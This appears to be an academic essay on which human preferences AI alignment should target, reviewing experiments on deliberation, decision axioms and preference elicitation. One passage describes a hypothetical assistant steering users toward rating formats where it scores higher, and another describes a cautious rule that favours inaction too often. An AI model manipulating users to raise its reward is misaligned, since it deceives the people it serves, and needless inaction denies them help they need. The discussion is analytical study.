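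Yudkowsky first responded to this uncertainty by treating prohibitions and instructions differently. Suppose our very distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thought this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not urging them to fill their lives with cheesecake. Later in the same document, he moved these rules out of the machine's starting design because he feared requiring so much agreement would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

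Yudkowsky recommends more caution to human helpers. They should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligence, which he thinks calls for different precautions. But when nobody can test a model's long-range predictions, the rule for human helpers seems safer for its developer to follow, because it limits the system to improvements that real people can undergo and then report on.

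## Judgments reached after deliberation

A deliberated judgment is the answer a person gives after actually reflecting on a question or discussing it. For example, she might think about it for an hour, or discuss it with strangers for a weekend, and then answer again. A developer can observe this answer, but not what she would want after a thousand years of reflection. Her answer may still differ from what a perfectly informed and rational version of her would want.

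In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose such judgments as the target for powerful institutions and AI systems. They start from Thomas Hobbes, who described the will as the last appetite or aversion before a person acts. They define a person's will as their final deliberate judgments "across all possible futures", and the will of humanity as the set of everyone's wills. But nobody has deliberated about more than a few possible futures, so a system would have to predict people's judgments about the rest, as it would have to predict an idealized preference.

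### Savage's second thoughts

In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some imaginary gambles, and Savage's choices contradicted his own theory of rational choice. Savage later set out the problem as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
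| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose A over B, but D over C. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, such tickets shouldn't affect the choice. Without them the two pairs are identical, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Once Savage saw this, he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais didn't think the original choices were a mistake. Gamble A guarantees a fortune, which is a reason not to risk it on B, while C and D will probably pay nothing.

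In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would side with Savage. They asked 29 participants to make hypothetical choices, showed them an argument against what they had chosen, and let them choose again. Violations of Savage's principle remained common. In a second experiment, participants read arguments for both sides before choosing. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, call the results puzzling. Participants found the argument against the principle more convincing, but in Allais's problem most of them chose as Savage's theory requires. Their choices therefore point to a different deliberated judgment than their view of the arguments does.

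Benjamin and colleagues also doubt that experimenters can balance such arguments, because one may put more pressure on participants than the other. Later researchers tried to avoid this problem by showing people where their own answers conflicted.

### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. For each rule, participants decided whether to have their choices determined by the rule or to choose for themselves. If a participant selected the transitivity rule and preferred A to B and B to C, her choice between A and C would automatically be A. Any decision could determine her pay.

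Six of the rules were standard axioms of decision theory, and six others were their opposites, such as a rule that would pick C over A in the same example. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposites to check whether participants were agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered. On average, about 85% of participants accepted a standard rule and 11% accepted an opposite one.

Participants then chose from 33 sets of lotteries. Those who had accepted a standard rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, so accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both, or do neither.

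| What participants did | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Did both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule | 3% | 11% |

When participants resolved a conflict with a standard rule in one direction or the other, they sided with the rule 79% of the time, compared with 36% for opposite rules. If pressure from the experimenters explained all the revisions, participants should have sided with both kinds of rule equally often.

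Participants changed their choices to fit some rules much more often than others. One standard rule says that if someone picks a lottery from a set of three, she should still pick it after one of the others is removed. Participants changed their choices to fit this rule in 78% of conflicts, and to fit transitivity in 66%. They did so in only 34% for the independence axiom, which concerns gambles that become part of a larger gamble. People may reject that axiom on reflection, or they may not have understood why their choices violated it.

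A follow-up with 500 people online tested independence again. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite just as often. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to less attentive participants, which is plausible, since more of them accepted the opposite rule in the first place. But since the two rates were equal, the online revisions are not evidence that people regard violations of independence as mistakes. Participants who scored above average on a test of cognitive reflection were about as likely to drop the axiom (30%) as to change their choices (27%). Those who scored below average sided with the axiom about twice as often as they dropped it.

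The conflicts that participants left in place are hard to interpret too. In a version of the experiment that charged participants $1 for making their own choice, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last, when they may have been tired. One participant in the online study remarked that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and switched them all to what the rule would pick. In that case the rule may have created a preference.

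### The same investments in seven formats

Benjamin and colleagues studied how people's choices conflict when the same options are presented differently. They asked 596 Cornell University students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments, presented in seven formats. These included a two-stage lottery and a single-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. The format affected the students' choices. In one example, 25% chose a particular investment when it was presented in two stages, and 43% chose it when it was presented in one.

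Participants then saw pairs of their own conflicting choices on the computer and judged whether the situations were "different enough that it makes sense to have different choices" or whether the choices should be the same. They could change either choice, both or neither. They did two rounds of this, and 237 of them repeated the whole procedure two to four weeks later.

Among these 237, the median number of conflicts, out of a possible nineteen, fell from six to two during the first session. It rose again before the second session, but not back to six, and ended at one. Over the whole experiment, the share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. About a third of participants finished with none, while 15% still had more than five.

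One kind of conflict remained about as common, at 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. In these cases, participants chose differently between two later investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe one. Under expected utility theory, the rejected investment is irrelevant, but some people apparently still think it matters after considering the question several times.

To measure the effect of being asked at all, the experimenters also showed participants pairs of choices that already agreed. Participants made these inconsistent only 1.9% of the time, but they resolved 46% of the real conflicts. This shows that they weren't changing answers at random. It doesn't rule out pressure towards consistency, because someone who thinks the experimenter wants consistent answers would also leave a consistent pair alone. However, only about 1% of those who revised said they had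 chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted.

Circular choices declined even more, from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%, but part of this decline came from the response format. Participants saw a message saying that the computer couldn't rank their options and inviting them to number the options from best to worst. A numbered list can't contain a circle, so accepting the invitation automatically made their choices transitive. Participants declined in 27% of cases, but those who accepted had no way to say that they wanted the circle.

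When participants explained why they had revised a choice, they said in 46% of the answers that the original choice had been a mistake, and in another 38% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the axioms because they think deliberation helped people understand their preferences better. The second answer fits equally well with Slovic's view that people construct preferences while answering, in which case the original choice wasn't necessarily an error.

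If participants were approaching a stable preference, their final choices in the two sessions, held weeks apart, should match more often than their initial choices did. The share of matching choices rose only slightly, from 68.1% for initial choices to 72.2% for final ones, or from 72.5% to 77.7% among participants who saw the same sums of money in both sessions. In that group, reflection reduced mismatches between sessions by about a fifth, whereas it had reduced conflicts across formats within a session by almost two-thirds.

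The participants always answered by choosing, so the experiment doesn't show whether reconsideration would reconcile ratings with comparisons.

### A different way of arranging the revisions

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure had favoured the axioms. Strange opposite rules might make the standard ones look more attractive, and nothing in the lotteries showed why a sensible person might break a rule. They therefore dropped the opposite rules, called the others "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules", and let all participants revise, including those who had never accepted a rule. They also chose lotteries in which someone might regret following the rule:

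| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but Gamble 1 has a 42% chance of €9 and Gamble 2 only 38%. Gamble 1 is therefore better by the standard axiom of dominance. But if the outcome in the last column occurs, someone who chose Gamble 1 gets nothing and knows that she would have won €30 with Gamble 2. In an earlier experiment with similar gambles, 42% of 90 people chose the dominated one.

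Herweg and colleagues tested four axioms on 237 people. They classed a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up accepting and following the axiom, and as intentional if the participant rejected the axiom and continued to violate it. Of the 240 violations that fit either description, 70% were intentional. Acceptance of the axioms also fell, to an average of 61%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Nielsen and Rehbeck's, because the two teams counted inaction differently. Suppose a participant doesn't accept a rule, breaks it, and clicks through the revision screens without changing anything. Nielsen and Rehbeck would never have shown her the conflict, while Herweg and colleagues count her as breaking the rule on purpose. She may have, but she may also have been bored, or she may have wanted to choose for herself and expected her choices to follow the rule. The new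 experiment changed the lotteries, the wording and the revision screens at once, so it can't show which change mattered.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a replication with 451 people. They confirm that people say they want to follow the axioms, but find evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six, transitivity and the rule about removing an option from a set of three. They suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

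Transitivity matters most for a system that has to rank options, and the two 2026 papers disagree about it. In Herweg and colleagues' experiment, significantly more violations of transitivity were intentional than mistaken. Deliberation seems to remove some circular choices, but how many depends on how the experimenter presents the circularity and what participants can do about it.

### When people deliberate together

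Group discussion gives people access to each other's knowledge and arguments, but it also exposes them to social pressure. The best-known format is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, send them briefing material with competing arguments, and bring them together, often for a weekend. Participants talk in small moderated groups, question experts, and then answer the survey again. Their answers might change because of the briefing, the experts, the discussion, or the extra time to think.

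Discussion can make a group's preferences more orderly without making its members agree. Suppose a town must choose between low, medium and high spending on a park, and its residents fall into three equal groups:

| Residents | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| First third | Low, medium, high | Low, medium, high |
| Second third | Medium, high, low | Medium, high, low |
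| Last third | High, low, medium | High, medium, low |

Before the discussion, majority preferences form a cycle, as in the example of the three groups of idealized selves. Afterwards, medium beats both alternatives, although nobody has changed their favourite. The new rankings are single-peaked, which means the options lie along one line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Majority preferences can't form a cycle when everyone's ranking is single-peaked along the same line.

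Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean looked for this effect in deliberative polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They found that participants' rankings came closer to being single-peaked, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about the policies themselves did not generally increase. The move toward single-peakedness helps make a group's ranking determinate, but the organizers may influence which line people use. A briefing that arranges the park plans by cost could lead to a different winner from one that arranges them by how much wild land they preserve.

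It is less clear that separate groups would reach the same conclusion about the same issue. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 people from two Colorado cities discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, with each group drawn from one city. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder became more liberal, and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Afterwards, members of each group agreed more with each other, but the two cities' views differed more.

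Deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing people with different views. In 2022, Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues examined the small groups in 21 such polls and found no strong or routine tendency for groups to become more uniform or more extreme. The contrast with Colorado suggests that composition, briefing and moderation matter, but doesn't show how much each contributes. Groups in one poll also share the same briefing and experts, which could lead them to similar conclusions. A stricter test would have two independent organizers each write their own briefing on one issue and recruit separate samples.

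### Agreement through conformity

An AI mediator can remove some of the pressure of a face-to-face discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, describes the Habermas Machine, a system built on language models. Participants write down their opinions privately. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and puts forward the one with the most predicted support. Participants criticize it, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

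Part of that convergence could reflect how well the system words its statements. A vague statement that everyone accepts may leave the original disagreement intact, and participants might move towards a fluent summary without hearing a new argument. The mediator also relies on predicted rankings, so a developer who used it to learn what people want would first have had to choose how to elicit the rankings it was trained on.

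The same caution applies when annotators discuss a disagreement before they settle on a label. Suppose 60% of annotators would privately prefer response A to response B, and developers put them into random groups of five. If everyone follows whoever speaks first, each group is unanimous, but two groups reach the same verdict only 52% of the time, as often as two annotators who had never discussed anything. If each group instead took a secret majority vote without discussion, two groups would match 57% of the time. In this example, discussion produces perfect agreement within groups but makes the labels less repeatable than a secret vote would.

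Developers can detect this if they collect private answers before and after the discussion and give some of the same pairs to separate groups. Asking annotators to write down their reasons is cheaper than a discussion and removes the social pressure. Benjamin and colleagues review two papers on risky decisions in which writing down reasons reduced or eliminated differences between formats. But they warn that putting reasons into words makes people worse at some other tasks, including some decisions that depend on feelings.

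Deliberation is also slow. In Benjamin and colleagues' experiment, participants spent about an hour on fewer than forty choices. A developer who needs many thousands of comparisons could ask people to deliberate on a small sample and train a model to predict how they would revise the rest of their answers.

### Accepting how a judgment came about

A defender of deliberated judgments can admit that different procedures lead to different conclusions, and still argue that a person's considered answer has authority because she accepts how she reached it. She saw that her earlier answers conflicted, could have kept both, and decided which one to change. Her considered answer doesn't have to match a preference she had beforehand, so the defence also covers the participants who said that the questions had changed what they wanted. People similarly accept a jury's verdict after a fair trial, even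 though another jury might have decided differently.

A person's acceptance of the process behind her judgment means less if she doesn't know what influenced her. People in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they had never made, and a member of a group may not notice that she is following the first speaker. A better test would tell her about the alternatives. Someone who had changed her choices to fit a "decision rule" could learn that many people reject the rule when the lotteries show what they might regret, and then try that version herself. She would have more reason to trust her conclusion if she reached it again. But if she reached the opposite one, she would have two conflicting judgments, each from a process she had accepted, so her acceptance couldn't decide between them.

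The defence also applies most clearly to the person who deliberated. A patient who has thought carefully about two treatments has a strong claim to have her doctor, or an AI assistant, follow her conclusion. An annotator who deliberates does not gain the same authority over a user who took no part. Defenders of deliberative polls reply that a random sample shows what the whole public would think if everyone had deliberated. But most people never had that discussion, and the claim is only as reliable as the evidence that another sample, with a different briefing, would have reached the same conclusion.

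## Whether every target carries a procedural choice

A person who deliberates twice can reach opposite conclusions by processes she accepts equally. The other candidate targets have similar trouble with some pairs of options. A sceptic could argue that this is unavoidable, because any target that represents a person's preferences must include a choice about how to ask her.

Suppose a patient has read everything there is to know about two treatments, surgery and tablets. When her doctor asks her to choose, she picks surgery. When he asks her to rate each treatment out of ten, she gives the tablets the higher score. The sceptic argues as follows:

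1. A target is this patient's preference only if it depends on some response that she gives or would give.
2. She gives every response under some conditions, such as a format, a wording and an amount of time.
3. For some pairs of options, her response changes with the conditions, and no neutral fact shows which conditions should count.
4. For those pairs, the target therefore depends on someone's choice of conditions.

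A fact is neutral if people could accept it as a reason to trust one answer over the other without first agreeing on how patients should decide. For example, if the patient had confused the two columns of the rating form, that would be a neutral reason to ignore her ratings.

The conclusion applies only to some pairs of options. If the patient ranks both treatments above no treatment however the doctor asks, then his choice of conditions doesn't matter for those comparisons. The argument also doesn't imply that the choice is arbitrary. A developer may have good reasons for choosing particular conditions, but those reasons will be based on views about how people should decide, not on the patient's existing preferences.

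### Preferences and wellbeing as facts about a person

A realist about preferences denies that they depend on responses. On this view, the patient's preference is a state of her mind that exists before the doctor asks and helps cause her answers.

The realist has to say which state this is. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish three meanings of "preference": a disposition to choose one option over another, a greater liking for it, and a judgment that it is better all things considered. A disposition doesn't help the realist much, because people are disposed to choose things under particular conditions, just as sugar dissolves in water but not in oil. The patient may not have made an overall judgment until the doctor asked for one. Liking is more promising, since people can like things without being asked about them. But the patient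 has tried neither treatment, so she may not like one more than the other.

The realist can accept that. If the patient has no ranking, a system that leaves the pair unranked has correctly learned a fact about her. Such a target involves no choice of conditions, but it gives the doctor no answer.

Another kind of realist makes the target the patient's wellbeing, meaning how well her life goes for her, whatever she says or chooses. This could be hard to learn, as the man who split a prize out of guilt suggests. Bernheim extends the problem to people whose guilt determines every choice. Suppose Adam and Ben have each won a prize, which they can donate, split with a friend or keep. Both always pick the most virtuous option available, because anything less would make them feel terrible. Leaving guilt aside, they would benefit from the three outcomes as follows:

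| What happens to the prize | Adam's wellbeing | Ben's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| He donates it | 1 | 3 |
| He splits it | 2 | 2 |
| He keeps it | 3 | 1 |

Adam and Ben both donate the prize when they can and split it when they can't. Their choices are identical and consistent. But if someone else took the decision away from them, they wouldn't feel guilty about the outcome, and Adam would be best off keeping his prize while Ben would be best off donating his. Offering them the chance to hand over the decision wouldn't reveal this difference, because they would feel guilty about handing it over too.

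Wellbeing could therefore be a fact that doesn't depend on any procedure, yet be impossible to learn from choices. A developer could ask Adam and Ben how satisfied they feel, but their answers might depend on the format of the question. Realism removes the procedural choice from the definition of the target, but the developer has to make a similar choice when measuring it. Realism still has an advantage, because if there is a fact to find, a developer can be wrong about it and has a reason to look for better measurements.

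Consistent answers wouldn't prove that such a fact exists. A shopper might choose a coat by checklist, rejecting every coat over £100, then every coat without a hood, then every coat that isn't blue. Bernheim cites a proof that choices made this way can look exactly like those of someone maximizing a utility function. If people decide by rules like these, with no coherent objectives behind them, he thinks a search for their "true" preferences is empty. Someone who defines preferences as dispositions to choose could reply that the checklist is the shopper's preference.

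### The preference that best explains every answer

Another reply is that the patient's preference is whatever best explains all her answers together. On this view, she gives every answer under some conditions, but her preference need not match her answer under any of them. An astronomer can similarly locate a planet using several telescopes that each distort the image differently, without treating any one of them as the standard.

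Just as the astronomer has a theory of optics, someone interpreting the patient's answers needs a theory of how people make mistakes. Observation alone cannot supply that theory, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming resource rationality, which means that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A person who acts out of habit, for example, may be saving herself the effort of planning. Under this assumption, answers that people have thought about for longer get more weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it may also avoid absurd explanations, such as Nora's anti-rational twin.

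If the patient chose in ten seconds but spent half an hour on her ratings, resource rationality would favour the tablets. Resource rationality is less helpful if she spent ten minutes on each. When choosing, she may have picked the treatment that was better on whatever mattered most to her. When rating, she may have started at five and added or subtracted points. Both are sensible ways to save effort. The interpreter would have to know how she would trade a longer life against side effects if she had unlimited time to say which one took her further from her preference, and that trade-off is part of what the interpretation was meant to reveal.

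A detailed model of both shortcuts might settle the matter, if just one ranking made both of her answers likely. But the model would depend on the assumption that people generally decide sensibly, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend partly for its normative appeal. Someone who thinks people are often foolish could interpret the same answers differently.

The best explanation may also contain no ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. The patient evaluates each treatment on separate grounds, such as comfort and length of life. She then weighs these evaluations, in a way that can depend on the context, and decides. If the doctor's question influences how she weighs them, the model can account for both of her answers without either being a mistake. The interpreter has then learned what she values without learning which treatment she prefers.

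### What belongs to the option

The sceptic assumes that surgery is the same option in both of the doctor's questions. If "surgery as a choice" and "surgery as something to rate" were different options, the patient would not have contradicted herself. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that if every feature of a situation became part of the options, each option would exist in only one situation, and a person's choices there would be no guide to any other situation.

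They suggest separating options from conditions by imagining that someone else takes over the decision. A car is red whoever chooses it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which a person makes up her mind is a condition of choosing, because it would no longer be the time of her decision if someone else decided. By this test, whether the patient chooses or rates is also a condition, since she would do neither if an assistant decided for her.

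Other cases are harder. A man may want to pick his mother's nursing home himself. If an assistant picks the same home, he may feel that he has let her down. The test treats who chooses as a condition, although it is part of what he cares about. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line between conditions and what a person cares about in different places. Their method works wherever they draw it, and when two analysts reach different conclusions because they drew it differently, the method shows where they disagree.

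Analysts must therefore decide what counts as part of the procedure before they can test whether a target is procedure-invariant. This is often easy, since few people would say that hearing an arbitrary number changes what a bottle of wine is. In harder cases, analysts may disagree about whether two answers conflict or respond to different questions.

### Neutral reasons to trust one answer

Nobody has to say which procedure counts for pairs that all reasonable procedures rank the same way, but the sceptic's objection requires only some pairs that they rank differently. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study still had some conflicts among their investment choices after reconsidering them. Further reflection might not remove these conflicts, because idealized versions of the same person may not converge.

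The patient's own standards may be more useful. She might believe that nobody should decide about surgery in the middle of the night, or while a surgeon waits for an answer. A developer who ignores answers given under those conditions is following her standards rather than imposing their own. Many such standards are also widely shared. Few people, for example, want decisions made under threat to count as their preferences.

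Personal standards can rule out many bad procedures, but they are less likely to settle the choice between two good ones. Someone who wants to be calm and well informed can meet that standard both when choosing and when rating. If the patient has never considered which format represents her better, the doctor could ask her.

### Asking which answer should count

Suppose the doctor shows the patient her two answers and asks which should count. When he has her choose between them, she picks her earlier choice. When he has her rate how well each one represents her, she gives her earlier ratings the higher mark. These new answers conflict in the same way as the original two, and asking her which of them should count would raise the same problem again.

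Using an example about fruit and cake, Bernheim and Rangel argued that deciding which choice should count is another choice situation. It contains all the options from the original situations, and its conditions include first picking a situation and then picking an option within it. They see "no logical stopping point" to such decisions. A person's answer at each level could contradict her answer at the level below, or her answers could form a circle.

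The regress is harmless if the answers don't depend on how the question is asked. If the patient says in every format that her choice should count, the doctor doesn't need to ask again. People may answer more consistently about procedures than about treatments, because the questions are more general. Most would presumably say, however they were asked, that a decision they made sober should override one they made drunk. Whether they would be as consistent about counting their choices over their ratings is an empirical question.

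One could also object that this kind of argument would undermine ordinary knowledge. People can check their eyesight only by using their senses again, yet nobody concludes that tables have no definite length. But eyes and rulers both respond to a length that the table has whether or not anyone measures it. For the comparison to hold for the patient, there would have to be a hidden preference of the kind realists propose, so the objection is only as strong as the case for realism.

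In practice, people end the regress with a decision. Many legal systems let patients write advance directives, which state what treatment they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. The law specifies what form a directive must take, and doctors follow the directive without asking whether a different form would have produced a different answer. The rules give patients control over their treatment, but lawmakers had to choose the rules.

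### Three strengths of invariance

How much the sceptical argument matters depends on how much invariance a target needs.

| The ranking must hold across | Example | What the argument threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental formats | The two treatments swap places on the page | Very little |
| Every procedure in a stated class | The patient chooses, rates and prices the treatments, with full information and enough time | A complete ranking, and any claim that the class is neutral |
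| All procedures | The doctor may use any method, including lies and threats | Nearly every ranking |

It is reasonable to require that a target not vary with incidental format. If the patient's answer depends on which treatment comes first on the page, a developer can show each order half the time and average the results. Equal weights are easy to justify here because the two orders are mirror images. Choosing and rating lack this symmetry, so averaging them would mean assuming that their distortions cancel. People can still disagree about which features are incidental, especially when the wording changes.

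A target can also be invariant across a stated class of procedures. Keeping only unambiguous choices guarantees this, but leaves gaps in the ranking wherever the procedures conflict. Someone still has to decide which procedures belong to the class, so a developer can truthfully say that a ranking holds across choosing, rating and pricing, but not that it is free of procedural choices.

A developer doesn't need a target that is invariant to every procedure. The sceptic is right that no useful target would be, since a sufficiently frightening threat could make the patient reverse almost any answer. Lacking such invariance is therefore little reason to reject a target.

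### Recording the conflict, abstaining or choosing a procedure

A developer who accepts the argument still has to decide how to handle the patient's two answers. The simplest response is to record each preference along with the procedure used to elicit it, noting that she favours surgery when choosing and tablets when rating.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, similarly propose that anyone who claims a model represents human preferences should say whose. They imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other favouring an option. A model that swaps those figures is wrong about both groups, but its overall average of 50% is correct. The same could happen with procedures. If 80% of patients choose surgery but only 20% rate it higher, a model that predicts the reverse would still get the average right, and a developer who checked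 only the average would miss the error.

Indexing keeps all the information, but it doesn't tell an assistant which treatment to recommend. It could also create a bad incentive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a system whose reward depends on the context, such as the instructions it receives. If the system tries to maximize its total reward across contexts, it has a reason to steer people towards the contexts where it scores best. For example, if an assistant expected to score nine when users rated its answers and six when they compared them, it would gain by getting users to rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the system no preference between different sequences of contexts, though they say it is unclear how to build this at scale.

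Abstaining means leaving the pair unranked when the procedures disagree, which makes sense if the person has no ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The two options may be good and bad in such different ways that neither is better for her, and they aren't equally good either. An assistant that ranked them would be inventing a preference, so it should show her the conflict and let her decide. Her decision will still depend partly on how the assistant presents the options, but she will make it herself.

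A system can also abstain too much. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, discuss a cautious rule from Carroll and colleagues for people whose preferences may change. The rule permits a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might come to hold. Inaction always meets this requirement, so Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend it often. For the patient, inaction would mean no treatment, which she ranks last under both procedures, so a system that can't rank surgery against tablets should still recommend having one or the other.

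The remaining response is to pick a procedure and defend it. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic had compared people who design surveys to architects. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) extends the comparison with a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding faults when people construct preferences. They argue that the code must consider whether the purpose is prediction or design. A developer who wants to predict which reply users will click should ask them under similar conditions, including any time pressure. A developer who is deciding what replies the system ought to give has more reason to allow users time.

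*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an early attempt to apply such a code with two managers of oyster habitats. They learned the methods, practised them on a familiar decision and then used them on the problem at hand. Their answers appeared free of the prominence effect, in which people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they fill in a matching value, as in the road-safety study. Two people are too few to show that the training works in general. Trying to remove the effect also assumes that it is a fault, and someone who thinks people should focus on what matters most might disagree.

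Good standards for eliciting preferences could rule out bad methods and still permit more than one. Choosing and rating, for example, might both meet the standards but give the patient different rankings. The developer would then need another basis for picking one, such as which answer she can explain better or which method is harder for a company to manipulate.

A developer can combine these responses. Indexing takes little effort during data collection, and the records show where procedures conflict. When they do, the assistant can abstain if the person has time to decide for herself. If it has to act without her, it needs a ranking, and only defending a procedure provides one. The developer should then publish the defence so that the people affected can object.

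### Replacing or governing preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the main target. They argue that an AI system should follow normative standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a relevant stake has negotiated and agreed on. For a medical assistant, these might include explaining both treatments fairly, mentioning every serious side effect and leaving the decision to the patient. The assistant could meet those standards without knowing which treatment the patient prefers.

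When people set the standards, someone still has to make procedural choices about who takes part, whether they vote or negotiate, and what happens if they don't agree. These choices may do less damage than those involved in ranking treatments. People are likely to have firmer views on whether an assistant may hide a side effect than on how to trade comfort against length of life, so their answers may depend less on the format. This is a reason to prefer standards where they are enough.

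They are often not enough, because a good assistant also has to know what its user wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a single reward can be appropriate in narrow contexts such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. Even in these contexts, a traveller might weigh price against comfort differently when choosing a hotel than when rating one.

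Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems inevitably help to form people's preferences, so developers should limit how the systems do it. They propose five constraints. A system should avoid putting people's short-term wants and long-term values into serious conflict, and people should still endorse the results later. It should not change their preferences too much or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

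To apply the limit on influence, a developer compares a person's preferences with what they would have been under a baseline. Suppose the patient's leaning towards surgery would reach 70 on a 100-point scale after five conversations with an assistant, 54 if she only read a leaflet, and 66 if she talked to a doctor. If the limit is ten points, the assistant exceeds it when the leaflet is the baseline, but not when the doctor is. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline or the limits, and say that their constraints are "not uniquely correct". Whether the endorsement constraint is met also depends on when the developer asks the patient, since she may regret surgery after a week and be glad of it after a year.

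Measuring a preference can change it. Their proposal does address this problem, which indexing, abstaining and a building code can miss. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A developer who had the patient choose between the treatments every week, to check that the assistant wasn't influencing her too much, might strengthen her preference for whichever one she happened to pick first.
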